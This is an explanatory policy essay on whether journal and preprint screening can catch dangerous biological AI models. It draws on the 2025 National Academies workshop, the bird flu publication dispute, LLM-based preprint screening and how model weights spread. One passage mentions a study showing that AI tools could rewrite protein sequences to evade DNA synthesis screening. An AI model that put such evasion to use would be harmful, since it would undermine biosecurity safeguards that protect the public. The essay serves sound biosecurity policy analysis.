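# Can journal and preprint review be a backstop for AI-driven biological research?

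## What publication-stage review is and what a backstop must do

Publication-stage review is a journal or preprint server's screening of a life-science manuscript for misuse risk, done after the research is finished and before that outlet posts the paper. Editors took up the practice because laboratory research can be misused. An experiment that explains how a virus spreads can help a vaccine designer, but it can also help somebody who wants to start an outbreak. AI models trained on protein and genome sequences now raise the same concern, and biologists often release a working tool along with the paper. Publication-stage review could serve as a backstop for such work, meaning a last check that catches what earlier checks missed. How well it could do so depends on when it happens and on what editors can do once they are worried.

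Editors, scientists and officials discussed these problems at a workshop in Washington, DC, on April 3 and 4, 2025. The US National Science Foundation sponsored it, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine hosted it, and 250 people took part in person or online. Governments had written most of their guidance on dangerous biology for "wet labs", where people handle physical material. The organisers wanted to know how far that guidance fits *in silico* (computer-based) research, and how scientists could share such research responsibly. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records the workshop.

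That record is a set of workshop proceedings, which carry less authority than the Academies' consensus studies, in which a committee weighs evidence and speaks for the institution. Proceedings only record what people said, and under National Academies policy neither the planning committee nor the other participants endorse the statements in them. Two members of the planning committee, Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* and Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, work for publishers, so part of the testimony about review comes from people with a stake in it.

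### The terms

Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The definition is limited to direct misuse because almost any biology has some remote harmful use. The US government's policy of May 2024 covered research that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification", according to a footnote in the National Academies proceedings. An executive order rescinded that policy on May 5, 2025, a month after the workshop, and directed officials to replace it.

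*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) defines a biological AI model as one trained on substantial quantities of biological data or able to manipulate such data in a meaningful way. RFdiffusion, for example, generates new protein structures, and ProteinMPNN proposes amino acid sequences that would fold into a structure the user wants. Scientists use these tools to look for medicines and vaccines. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology told the National Academies workshop that the designs are hypotheses on a computer and become biological agents only when someone physically makes them. The risk therefore lies mostly in what a model would let a capable user do next, which is harder to judge from a paper than an experimental result is.

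The core of such a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights file can run and alter the model. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. The preprint server arXiv, which serves mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, receives about 20,000 papers a month. Most authors later send the same paper to a journal, so it can be screened twice, once by the server and once by the journal.

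### One manuscript, step by step

Suppose a university group has trained a model on protein sequences, including some from viruses. Its paper reports how well the model predicts the effects of mutations and links to the code and weights. The group submits the paper to one of the 16 journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose screening is unusually well documented.

*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes two initial checks that run in parallel. Software searches the manuscript for words and phrases of concern, including the names on the US government's list of select agents and toxins, while people go through a set of questions about the manuscript's dual-use potential. The questions matter more for a paper like the group's, which could easily pass the word search because a model can be useful for work on a listed virus that the paper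 never mentions. Pannu and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators of AI models should look at capabilities, because lists of pathogens are too rigid to keep up with the technology.

If either check flags a paper, it goes to the editor in chief, who can refer it to a special committee. The society set up this committee after a dispute over bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012. According to Gordon and colleagues, its members include current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. Few journals have that much in-house expertise.

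The group might instead post a preprint on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. Sever told the National Academies workshop that bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, also screen for potentially dangerous material, in a process that escalates as the apparent risk rises and that he likened to the microbiology society's. He also said that preprint servers evaluate papers much more loosely than clinical journals do, and that screeners need more resources and a better way of knowing what to worry about. Participants in the National Academies breakout groups, however, described preprint servers as fast-moving outlets without clear guidelines for assessing risk. Both descriptions may be right, because a server can have an escalation process and still lack a good rule for deciding which papers should enter it.

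Consulting experts doesn't settle the matter either. Vinson said that editors usually consult several experts in borderline cases and decide each one individually, and that journals lack a good general solution. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, told the National Academies workshop about the review of a paper his company wrote with Microsoft. The paper described a test showing that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some of the screening that DNA makers apply to orders. He said the reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on each reviewer's tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence, because information was cut from the text until everyone was satisfied.

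Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, reported the opposite. The outside experts who assessed the company's model before release agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. The developer ran this consultation and framed the question itself, so it is weak evidence of how a journal's referees would behave. But it does suggest that part of the disagreement comes from how editors put the question, which they could easily change.

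After the experts have advised, the editor has five options:

- Publish the paper as it stands. Kenneth Oye of MIT gave the National Academies workshop the example of a *Nature* editor who weighed the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided against any limit.
- Ask for changes. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) describes the usual pattern for papers on enhanced viruses: editors almost always chose full publication, generally asked for more detail about biosafety and biosecurity methods, and often ran an editorial alongside.
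- Redact, which means publishing the paper without certain details. Oye's example was Barbara Jasny, then an editor at *Science*, who received work on gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. She had no specific policy to follow, asked a range of experts including federal law enforcement, and limited what the journal printed.
- Arrange managed access, so that the text is public while the data, code or weights go only to users whom someone has checked. Dryad, a general repository for research data, offers a version of this. When its curators decide against publishing a dataset, they refer the authors to repositories with tighter control, as Jennifer Gibson of Dryad told the National Academies workshop.
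- Refuse the paper. The publisher Springer reserves this option in its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, for cases where the risk of misuse outweighs any benefit.

When a paper describes a model, redaction and managed access both conflict with journals' normal expectation that authors publish their data and code so others can check the results. Journals make exceptions on only a few grounds, including biosecurity, privacy and, more reluctantly, intellectual property. An editor who is worried about releasing the model's weights therefore has to waive that expectation. Managed access also needs someone to run it, and few journals are set up to do that.

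US policy also favours full publication. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research are either freely publishable or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* concludes that redaction is therefore not an option unless export controls apply. Editors, including Jasny, have still cut details, but case by case and without an official procedure.

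### The record so far

The microbiology society has the most visible record of reviewing papers for dual-use concerns. Gordon and colleagues wrote in February 2023 that its journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over such concerns, though they had published some with editorials. Two years later, Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. If those changes followed the pattern of the enhanced-virus papers, many of them added safety information and removed nothing.

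Other journals also appear to reject few manuscripts on biosecurity grounds. Nightingale's *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015) cites a study of 127 editors in chief, none of whom had refused a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone, but also reports that an editor at a 2008 meeting said their journal had turned down two. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) recounts that editors and advisory bodies eventually favored publication in the best-known disputes, which concerned the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, the bird flu experiments and the synthesis of horsepox virus. In the bird flu case, the NSABB had first recommended withholding details of the mutations. Imperiale, a founding member of the board, said that the journals, the authors and the US National Institutes of Health did not follow that advice.

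A record with no refusals has several possible explanations. Perhaps very few dangerous manuscripts arrive, because funders and universities have already stopped them or because such work is rare. Perhaps the bar for refusal is so high that no manuscript reaches it. Or the changes that editors ask for may remove the problem. Any of these would produce zero refusals, so we can't judge from the count alone whether screening works. To find out, someone would have to search published papers for those that the screeners should have caught.

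### What a backstop has to do

Take all the concerning work that earlier checks have missed, where "concerning" means that some part of it, such as the weights, the data or a method, should not be open to everyone. For publication-stage review to stop a given piece of that work, four things have to go right in sequence. Each has a share attached to it:

- *c* is the share of concerning work that reaches a reviewing outlet, one that actually screens for misuse.
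- *u* is the share of that work which is still unreleased when the review happens.
- *d* is the share of the still-unreleased work whose danger the screeners notice.
- *h* is the share of the noticed work for which a restriction holds, so that the sensitive part stays out of general reach.

The share that review stops is the product:

S = c × u × d × h

The shares are conditional, meaning that each is a fraction of what the previous step left. Multiplying them is therefore exact, without assuming that the steps are independent. However, each share has to come from the right group of papers. For example, a detection rate from ordinary virology manuscripts would be the wrong *d* for AI models that got past a funder and a university because they looked harmless.

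Some invented numbers illustrate how the product behaves. If c is 0.6, u is 0.3, and d and h are each 0.5, then 600 of 1,000 pieces of concerning work reach a reviewing outlet. Of these, 180 are still unreleased when a screener opens the file. Screeners notice 90 of them, and restrictions hold for 45. Review therefore stops 4.5% of the total, even though none of the four factors is below 0.3.

| Illustrative case | c | u | d | h | S |
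| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Screeners notice everything | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Screeners notice everything and every restriction holds | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Most work is still unreleased at review | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5% |

Perfect detection would double the result to 9%. Raising u to 0.9 would triple it to 13.5%, even with the same screeners. Even with perfect detection and unbreakable restrictions, the result could not exceed 18% (c × u), because the rest of the work either never reached the screeners or was already public.

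Doubling any one factor doubles S, so the factors differ only in how much each can grow. A factor of 0.3 can grow at most 3.3-fold, and a factor of 0.5 can only double. The largest possible gain therefore comes from raising the smallest factor. Here that is u, but only because of the values chosen for this example. If u were 0.9 and d were 0.1, training the screeners could raise S more.

There is a little evidence on the real value of c. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues wrote to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that answered, about 12 (7.7%) had a written dual-use policy. The survey is old, and fewer than half the journals replied. It may also understate c, since journals can handle such papers without a specific policy, as *Science* did when Jasny dealt with the gene-drive paper. Nine years later, though, *Rapid Proliferation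 of Pandemic Research* still found written policies at only a minority of life-science journals. Some developers of biological AI models never submit their work to a journal or preprint server.

There is reason to expect a low u, because authors can post weights before or during review, and a low d, because many reviewers have no training in what to look for. Of the two manuscripts that Nightingale describes being refused, one later appeared elsewhere. Two cases are too few to estimate h, but they show why it needs to be a separate factor in the product, because an editor can notice the danger and refuse the paper, and it can still be published elsewhere.

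A request for more biosafety detail may improve a paper, but it restricts nothing, so it adds nothing to S. According to Gordon and colleagues, the microbiology society's journals had withheld nothing up to February 2023. If any concerning manuscripts reached them before then, their review did not act as a backstop for those manuscripts, however carefully the committee read them.

Review can still be useful if S, the share of concerning work it stops, is low. Imperiale and others at the National Academies workshop favoured a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect layers together block most of what any one of them would let through. If earlier checks miss a share m of all concerning work, and review is the last layer, then m × (1 − S) gets out. With m at 10% and S at 4.5%, review lowers the share that gets out only from 10% to 9.55%, so it would be a mistake to rely on it to make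 up for weak earlier layers.

The product S counts every piece of work equally, so catching the worst model in a decade would barely change it. It also leaves out the burden of delaying harmless research and the effect of review on authors who change their plans because they expect it. For example, a group that drops viral sequences from its training data to avoid trouble with an editor has made its model safer, but S does not include this benefit.

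## Why review comes after the model exists

In late 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of papers on H5N1 bird flu that they were already considering. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Nobody had known whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each found mutations that let it spread that way between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had submitted his manuscript to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

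### The bird flu papers

The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts that autumn and advised publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that somebody could use to repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice on December 20, 2011. According to the official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board was unanimous and its members considered the advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The advice was non-binding. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with it and passed it on to the authors and editors.

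Flu researchers and health officials had good reasons to want the full details, so the plan depended on a secure system for giving the details only to them, and no such system existed. *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government created one, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* quotes a statement in which the editors of *Science* backed the board's mission but worried about keeping health information from responsible flu researchers.

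In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers because nobody could quickly set up a system that reached scientists in many countries and still kept the details confidential. Some also pointed out that the experiments used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed.

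The NSABB then reversed its advice. In March 2012 its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the information could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and that the benefits to surveillance would come slowly, if at all.

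Kawaoka's paper came out on May 2 and Fouchier's on June 22, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council volume. Imperiale was right that nobody followed the board's first advice. But the editors had been willing to redact the papers on a condition the government hadn't met, and the board had changed its mind before either paper appeared.

The review delayed publication. The papers appeared 134 and 185 days after the government announced the board's first advice. But the viruses existed in two laboratories before the board saw either manuscript, so the review could not have prevented their creation.

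### "Way too late"

Imperiale told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that the publication stage is "way too late in the process" to try to stop dangerous work. Members of the NSABB had written in 2012 that researchers and overseers should deal with dual-use problems early in a project, rather than after the work is finished or a manuscript is ready. Vinson described journals as the last step and said that both risk assessment and access controls need to come before submission. Sever also wanted the discussion to start earlier, with funders and researchers, before a paper reaches even a preprint server.

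Vinson and Sever have an interest in earlier assessment, which would spare publishers some difficult decisions, but the bird flu case supports their argument. The six dissenters on the NSABB were less worried about Kawaoka's data than about Fouchier's because Kawaoka had worked with less virulent strains, a choice he made before running the experiments. Someone reviewing a research plan can suggest a safer strain, but once the manuscript is finished, an editor can only decide how much of the result to print.

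Developers of AI models face similar early choices. Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that EvolutionaryScale excluded millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM3. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 also left out some viral data. An editor who wanted the same precaution after training would effectively be asking for a new model.

Imperiale also complained that most people who do this kind of review don't really know what the concerns are. He admitted that he, like most biologists, hadn't known about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. Moving the review earlier wouldn't fix this, because a funder's reviewers could be just as poorly prepared as a journal's. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that government funders may lack both the motivation and the expertise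 to act as gatekeepers on their own.

Early reviewers also have less information. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, said that the risks of many advances become apparent only once people are using them. The outcome of the bird flu experiments was also uncertain beforehand, which was part of the reason for doing them. Somebody assessing the proposals would have had to guess whether the virus could adapt to mammals, while the editors had the results. This is a good argument for keeping a late check in addition to an early one, but it does little to justify relying on a late check alone.

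### What changes when the result is a model

A reader of Fouchier's paper would still have had to make the virus, which takes a laboratory, a starting strain and considerable skill. A biological AI model is a working tool as soon as training ends, and anyone who has the weights can use it without reading the paper. An editor can remove the dangerous part of a manuscript by deleting a list of mutations, but deleting text about a model doesn't change the model.

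This also makes partial release harder. Sever suggested that scientists can publish some of their work first and then decide step by step how much more to reveal. Brase replied that this may not work for a system that designs biology, because people either have access to it or they don't, and once anybody has it the developer has lost control. That is true if the developer releases the weights, but it can also keep them on its own servers and let people send requests to the model. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative described this option as one point on a spectrum of access. It restricts use only while the developer controls every copy of the weights.

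A would-be attacker needs laboratory skills to use either a method or a model, because somebody still has to make what the model designs. But a model can be applied more widely. Fouchier's paper described particular changes to one virus, while a design model can produce candidates for targets that its developers never considered.

When training ends, normally only the developer's staff have the weights. They are in roughly the position of the two flu groups in December 2011, who had made something worrying that few others could reproduce. If the developer waits for the review before releasing the weights, an editor can still influence who gets them, so it is too strong to say that review comes too late. If the weights are already public, the editor's decision affects only the description of the model. The factor u, the still-unreleased share, represents this difference.

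The size of u depends on the authors' habits. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop about two routes for releasing a model. On the traditional route, a journal screens the manuscript, referees review it, and the authors typically release the model when the final paper appears. On the open route, the authors can release the weights, code and data whenever they choose, whether before submission, with the preprint or later.

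ESM-2 and ESMFold, two protein models from researchers at Meta, show how the open route can work. ESM-2 learns patterns in protein sequences, and ESMFold predicts protein structures. One paper describes both, and its preprint number on bioRxiv carries the date July 20, 2022. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists the release of ESM-2 under August 2022, and the release notes there for the *fair-esm* package list ESMFold under November. The peer-reviewed version of the paper came out in *Science* in 2023, after both models had been released.

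| Model | Preprint | Model release | Journal paper | Preprint to release | Release to journal paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 | July 20, 2022 | August 2022 | 2023 | 12 to 42 days | at least 4 months |
| ESMFold | July 20, 2022 | November 2022 | 2023 | 104 to 133 days | at least 1 month |

The gaps are ranges or minimums because the release notes give only months and the journal date here is only a year. Even so, ESM-2 had been publicly available for at least four months when the journal paper appeared. If the editors had decided at the last moment that the model was dangerous, they could have changed or rejected the paper, but the weights would still have been public.

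The preprint server was better placed than the journal because its screeners handled the paper before the release of either model, but preprint screening was the looser check. bioRxiv could only have declined to post the manuscript, since it had no control over where else the researchers put their model. The journal's referees may also have seen the paper before August 2022, depending on when it was submitted, but the release came before the journal published the paper.

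Nothing about ESM-2 suggests that anyone should have held it back, and two models from one paper are too few to show what most developers do. Google DeepMind worked in the opposite order with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It published the paper before it released the weights, so review could in principle have shaped that release.

A participant at the workshop pointed out that a decision to withhold something can be revisited at any time, while an open release is permanent. Keeping a model's weights private during review only delays their release if reviewers find nothing wrong, but if the weights are already public when reviewers find a problem, nobody can recall other people's copies. A journal that wanted its misuse screening to be effective would therefore have to ask authors to keep the weights private until it had reached a decision, though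 authors who disliked that condition could still go to another journal.

### What a reviewer can judge from a manuscript

Even if the authors do wait, the editor has a manuscript that describes how the researchers trained the model and how it scored on the tests they chose. But the model can do things that nobody has tested. One participant in the National Academies workshop gave the example of AlphaFold, whose developers built it to predict a protein's structure from its sequence. Other researchers later found that they could design proteins by running this kind of calculation in reverse, starting from the protein they wanted and searching for a sequence that would produce it. To flag this use, a referee reading the original paper would have had to think of something that hadn't occurred to its authors.

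A better assessment would involve running the model. EvolutionaryScale's staff do this before release, on tasks they chose as relevant to risk, including predicting how well mutated proteins work and designing proteins in areas of concern, such as viral proteins. They also check how much leaving out particular training data reduces the risk, then ask outside experts to assess the model against set criteria. This work requires access to the weights, computing power, and people who understand both the software and the biology. Few volunteer referees could do it alongside an ordinary review.

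Even a reviewer with all of that couldn't run the most direct test of a dangerous capability, because the test is itself dangerous. Diggans, of Twist Bioscience, explained that nobody can make the proteins a model proposes in a laboratory and see whether they would be good weapons. EvolutionaryScale uses peaceful tasks as substitutes. Success on these shows that a model can design working proteins of some kind, but a reviewer would have to infer whether the skill carries over to a toxin. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested running the riskiest experiments in government facilities under strict controls. That might give better answers, but a journal can't order such a test, and it would probably take far longer than a normal review.

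Another participant thought this demand for proof was misplaced. In their view, researchers should stop if a model has a 50% chance of producing something worse than the most dangerous existing viruses, and they don't need to run an experiment before deciding that. I think most people would accept that rule, but it is hard to estimate the probability.

 

The bird flu review shows how hard that is even in favourable conditions. The 18 voting members of the NSABB had the full manuscripts, the authors in the room and a classified briefing. They still disagreed about whether Fouchier's mutated virus was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority thought it didn't appear to be both, and the dissenters thought it appeared to be as dangerous as the strain it came from. Both groups were assessing a specific virus with a known list of mutations, which is much more information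 than a referee gets from a table of benchmark scores.

Reviewers also see one paper at a time, while capabilities can build up across several. A workshop participant gave the example of one study that publishes a way to get from A to B and a later study that proposes to publish a way from B to C. Each step may look harmless even if it is dangerous for people to be able to get from A to C. Most participants in the discussion saw this accumulation as a significant risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, raises a related concern about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. An agent that operates several biological tools may have abilities that evaluating each part separately doesn't reveal.

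No reviewer could check every combination. If 1,000 tools are already public, a new one can be combined with one of them in 1,000 ways and with two of them in 499,500 ways. Nearly all of these combinations will be useless, but somebody has to know which ones to check.

Late review does have one advantage when results accumulate across papers. Someone reviewing the paper on B to C can find out that A to B is already public, whereas the reviewer of the earlier paper could not have anticipated the later one. Rejecting the later paper would also leave the public route from A to C incomplete, at least until another group publishes the same step. Accumulation is therefore a worse problem for a funder assessing a proposal than for an editor assessing a manuscript, provided the editor checks what has already been published.

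### Screening preprints by machine

An editor has to pick out the worrying papers before anyone can make these judgements. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested whether software could do this for bioRxiv. They collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. This left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

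The researchers then took the 1,000 most recent of these and had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, score each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered types of DURC, such as making a pathogen more virulent. Three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five covered sensitive detail, such as infectious doses or ways to synthesise an agent. The model scored every paper three times, with the categories in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

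They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 142 met the threshold on a pandemic-pathogen criterion, 114 on a DURC criterion and 53 on sensitive detail, with some papers counted more than once. At the same rate, they would flag about 550 of the 2,361 papers, or 1% of the whole collection. A small team of experts could read that many, since it comes to about five a week over two years. The estimate is rough because the newest 1,000 papers aren't a random sample.

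All the flagged papers were already public, so bioRxiv's screeners had let them through. They may have been right to. One paper that Sharma and colleagues discuss describes how a bat coronavirus enters human cells and evades their defences, which helps explain how such viruses jump to people. It later appeared in the journal *PLoS Pathogens*. The researchers say that a flag reflects what information is available and doesn't establish intent or a practical ability to cause harm.

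There are several reasons to treat the count of 232 with caution:

- The software read only titles and abstracts. It never saw the methods sections, supplementary files or code, where the most usable details normally are.
- No large group of human experts checked the scores, so we don't know how many of the flagged papers a specialist would worry about, or how many worrying papers the software missed.
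- The result depends heavily on which language model does the scoring. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected papers an average of 1.16 across all the criteria, while gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model, gave them 0.19. With the same threshold, the second model would probably have flagged far fewer.
- Repeated runs agreed only moderately. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4.1's values ran from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the usual minimum for reliable conclusions. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the minimum for exploratory work, and one of those got there only by rounding.
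- The labels don't match. In the figure showing the scores, criterion D4 is altered host range and D6 is altered tissue tropism, meaning a change in which tissues a pathogen infects. In the table of agreement between runs, D4 is enhanced transmissibility and D6 is immune evasion. Altered host range was the most common DURC flag, at 3.5% of papers, but a reader can't be sure which agreement figure belongs to it.

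Sharma and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss:120b to score two comparison sets. The average score was 0.020 for 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 0.001 for 500 random arXiv papers. This is decent evidence that the software doesn't raise false alarms about ordinary science, but much weaker evidence that it catches dangerous science, because neither set contained papers that experts had already identified as dangerous.

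For AI models, the keyword search is probably the biggest weakness. Like the microbiology society's word search, it can miss a model whose paper names no listed pathogen, and here such a paper would never reach the scoring stage. The low scores among the rejected papers don't settle whether that matters, because they could mean either that none of those papers was worrying or that criteria written for pathogens give a design tool a low score whatever it can do. To catch papers on such tools, a server would need to ask authors at submission whether they are releasing a trained model, what data they trained it on, and whether the weights are already public.

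## How models spread through code repositories and model hubs

Suppose the university group from the earlier example openly releases its protein model on the day it submits the manuscript. It puts the code on GitHub, a site where programmers store software and track changes, and the weights on Hugging Face, a model hub that hosts large files for download. If the journal's editors decide six months later that the model is dangerous, other people may already have copied, repackaged and altered it, and the editors have influence only over the group that submitted the manuscript.

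### From upload to wide use

GitHub users can fork a repository, which copies it to their own account, where they can change it as they like. Some participants in the National Academies workshop called code repositories "viral" for this reason, while one said that journal articles spread "more linearly". The editors could ask the group to delete its repository, but GitHub keeps the existing forks of a public repository when the owner deletes the original. Copies on people's own computers also survive.

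Weights are almost as easy to copy, because the files are fairly small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey by a research organisation that tracks AI models, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most of them have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, which is common, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 GB, less than many film files. Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, would take up only about 80 GB.

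Suppose 100 people have downloaded the group's weights, and the group asks them all to delete their copies. If each person has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With 20 downloaders, it is only 36%. The real chance is probably lower, because the group usually doesn't know who has the file, and somebody who wanted it for a weapon would be the least likely to comply. After a public release there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", according to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

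Next, somebody makes the model easier to use. Research code often fails on other people's computers because it needs particular versions of other software. A Docker container solves this by bundling the program with everything it needs, and a precompiled binary is a file that the user can run directly. One workshop participant thought that both were riskier than code on GitHub. Another thought source code might be more dangerous, because people can adapt it in ways its authors never intended. Both could be right, since packaging lets more people use the model and source code lets skilled people change what it does. Whoever packages or adapts the model needn't be an author of the paper, and a journal has no influence over someone who never submitted anything to it.

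Other users may run the model in a hosted notebook, a document containing code that runs on a company's computers, through a service such as Google Colab. They need only a browser. Many notebooks download the weights from their original address each time they run, so they stop working if the group deletes the file. They work again once someone changes the address to that of a copy.

Finally, other researchers fine-tune the model, training it further on new data for their own tasks. Epoch AI found that 253 of its 1,196 models, about one in five, were fine-tuned from an existing model. Meta's ESM-2 was the base for 58 of them, and the next most popular base, ProtBERT, for 15. These counts include only fine-tuned models described in a paper, so the true numbers are probably higher. Each fine-tuned model has its own weights file and often its own paper, perhaps in a different journal. The editors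 at *Science*, which published ESM-2, would have had no control over any of the 58 if they had later changed their minds about it.

Some participants in the National Academies workshop considered journals a lower-risk outlet partly because they can withdraw papers. Withdrawal helps when the danger lies in the text and few people have read it. But a retraction mainly warns readers not to rely on the findings, and it does not disable a working model.

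A takedown could still help in the first few hours, when few people have the files, but announcing it in advance can prompt more people to copy them. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, announced a ban on models that depict real people after pressure from payment processors, and gave uploaders a short period before removal. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put them on Hugging Face. Image models have a large community of hobbyists, whereas an obscure virology model might have nobody willing to repost it, although one person would be enough.

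Because of these mechanics, developers can revisit a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release one. That asymmetry is a good reason for caution when a developer is unsure about a particular model, but we can't infer from it how common or how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one model in 200 were dangerous, withholding every model until somebody had checked it would delay 199 harmless models for each dangerous one. Withholding also isn't fully reversible. The developer can release the file later, but other researchers will have lost time, and another group may have released something similar, which would leave the first developer with little to decide.

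### How open the riskiest tools are

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify the biological AI tools that most need attention (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They gathered 1,131 tools from published papers, expert suggestions and targeted searches, narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, and selected 57 to represent eight categories, such as protein engineering and viral vector design. They then gave each one a combined score for misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

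RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can help predict which mutations would let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the index as placing 23% of the highest-performing tools (13 of 57) in the high-misuse "Red" group, and describes 61.5% of that group as fully open source, which corresponds to 8 of 13. One tool more or fewer would have made the second figure 69% or 54%. The researchers chose this very small group deliberately, so the figure can't be applied to biological AI in general. Availability was also part of the score, so being open may have helped some tools reach the Red group, and the figure can't show that dangerous tools are more open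 than harmless ones. Still, at least eight tools that worried the assessors were already openly available, and no editor could control their release.

Outsiders can't check whether a journal or preprint server reviewed those eight before their release because, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues), the index doesn't disclose which 57 tools it assessed. Withholding the list is a reasonable precaution, since publishing the names of the most misusable tools would also help people who want to misuse them.

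The index will also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building a successor that will track new tools continuously. It is also building a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developers enter. RAND doesn't intend the calculator as a safety certificate, but an editor could reasonably ask authors for the result.

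The best field-wide numbers come from Epoch AI. Its researchers searched academic databases, used language models to identify papers that introduced a biological AI model, and recorded what each developer had shared in overlapping categories.

| What the developer shared | Share of models | What an outsider can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code for running the model | 58% | Run the model, given the weights |
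| Training data | 46% | Train a similar model, given a method |
| Training code | 28% | Repeat the training, given data and computing power |
| Weights | 23% | Run, copy and alter the model |

The 23% looks inconsistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes most biological AI tools as open-weight. Part of the difference may come from Epoch AI's method, which used a language model to read the papers and marked a biological model as open-weight only if the language model found an explicit statement saying so. A paper that linked to a repository without mentioning the weights would count as having open code, even if the repository also contained the weights. The true share is therefore probably above 23%, but estimating how far above would require checking the repositories.

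### Few models have safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions a study in which only 3% (about 11) of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The source is probably an earlier version of Epoch AI's database. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported safeguards for fewer than 3% of more than 360 models.

The 2026 survey found documented safeguards for 3.2% of models, slightly more than in 2025. But Epoch AI included frontier language models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and 95% of those have safeguards. Among the other models the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. There is no sign of improvement, but we can't conclude that practice has got worse since 2025, because the earlier database concentrated on recent models at the frontier, and Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have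 more safeguards.

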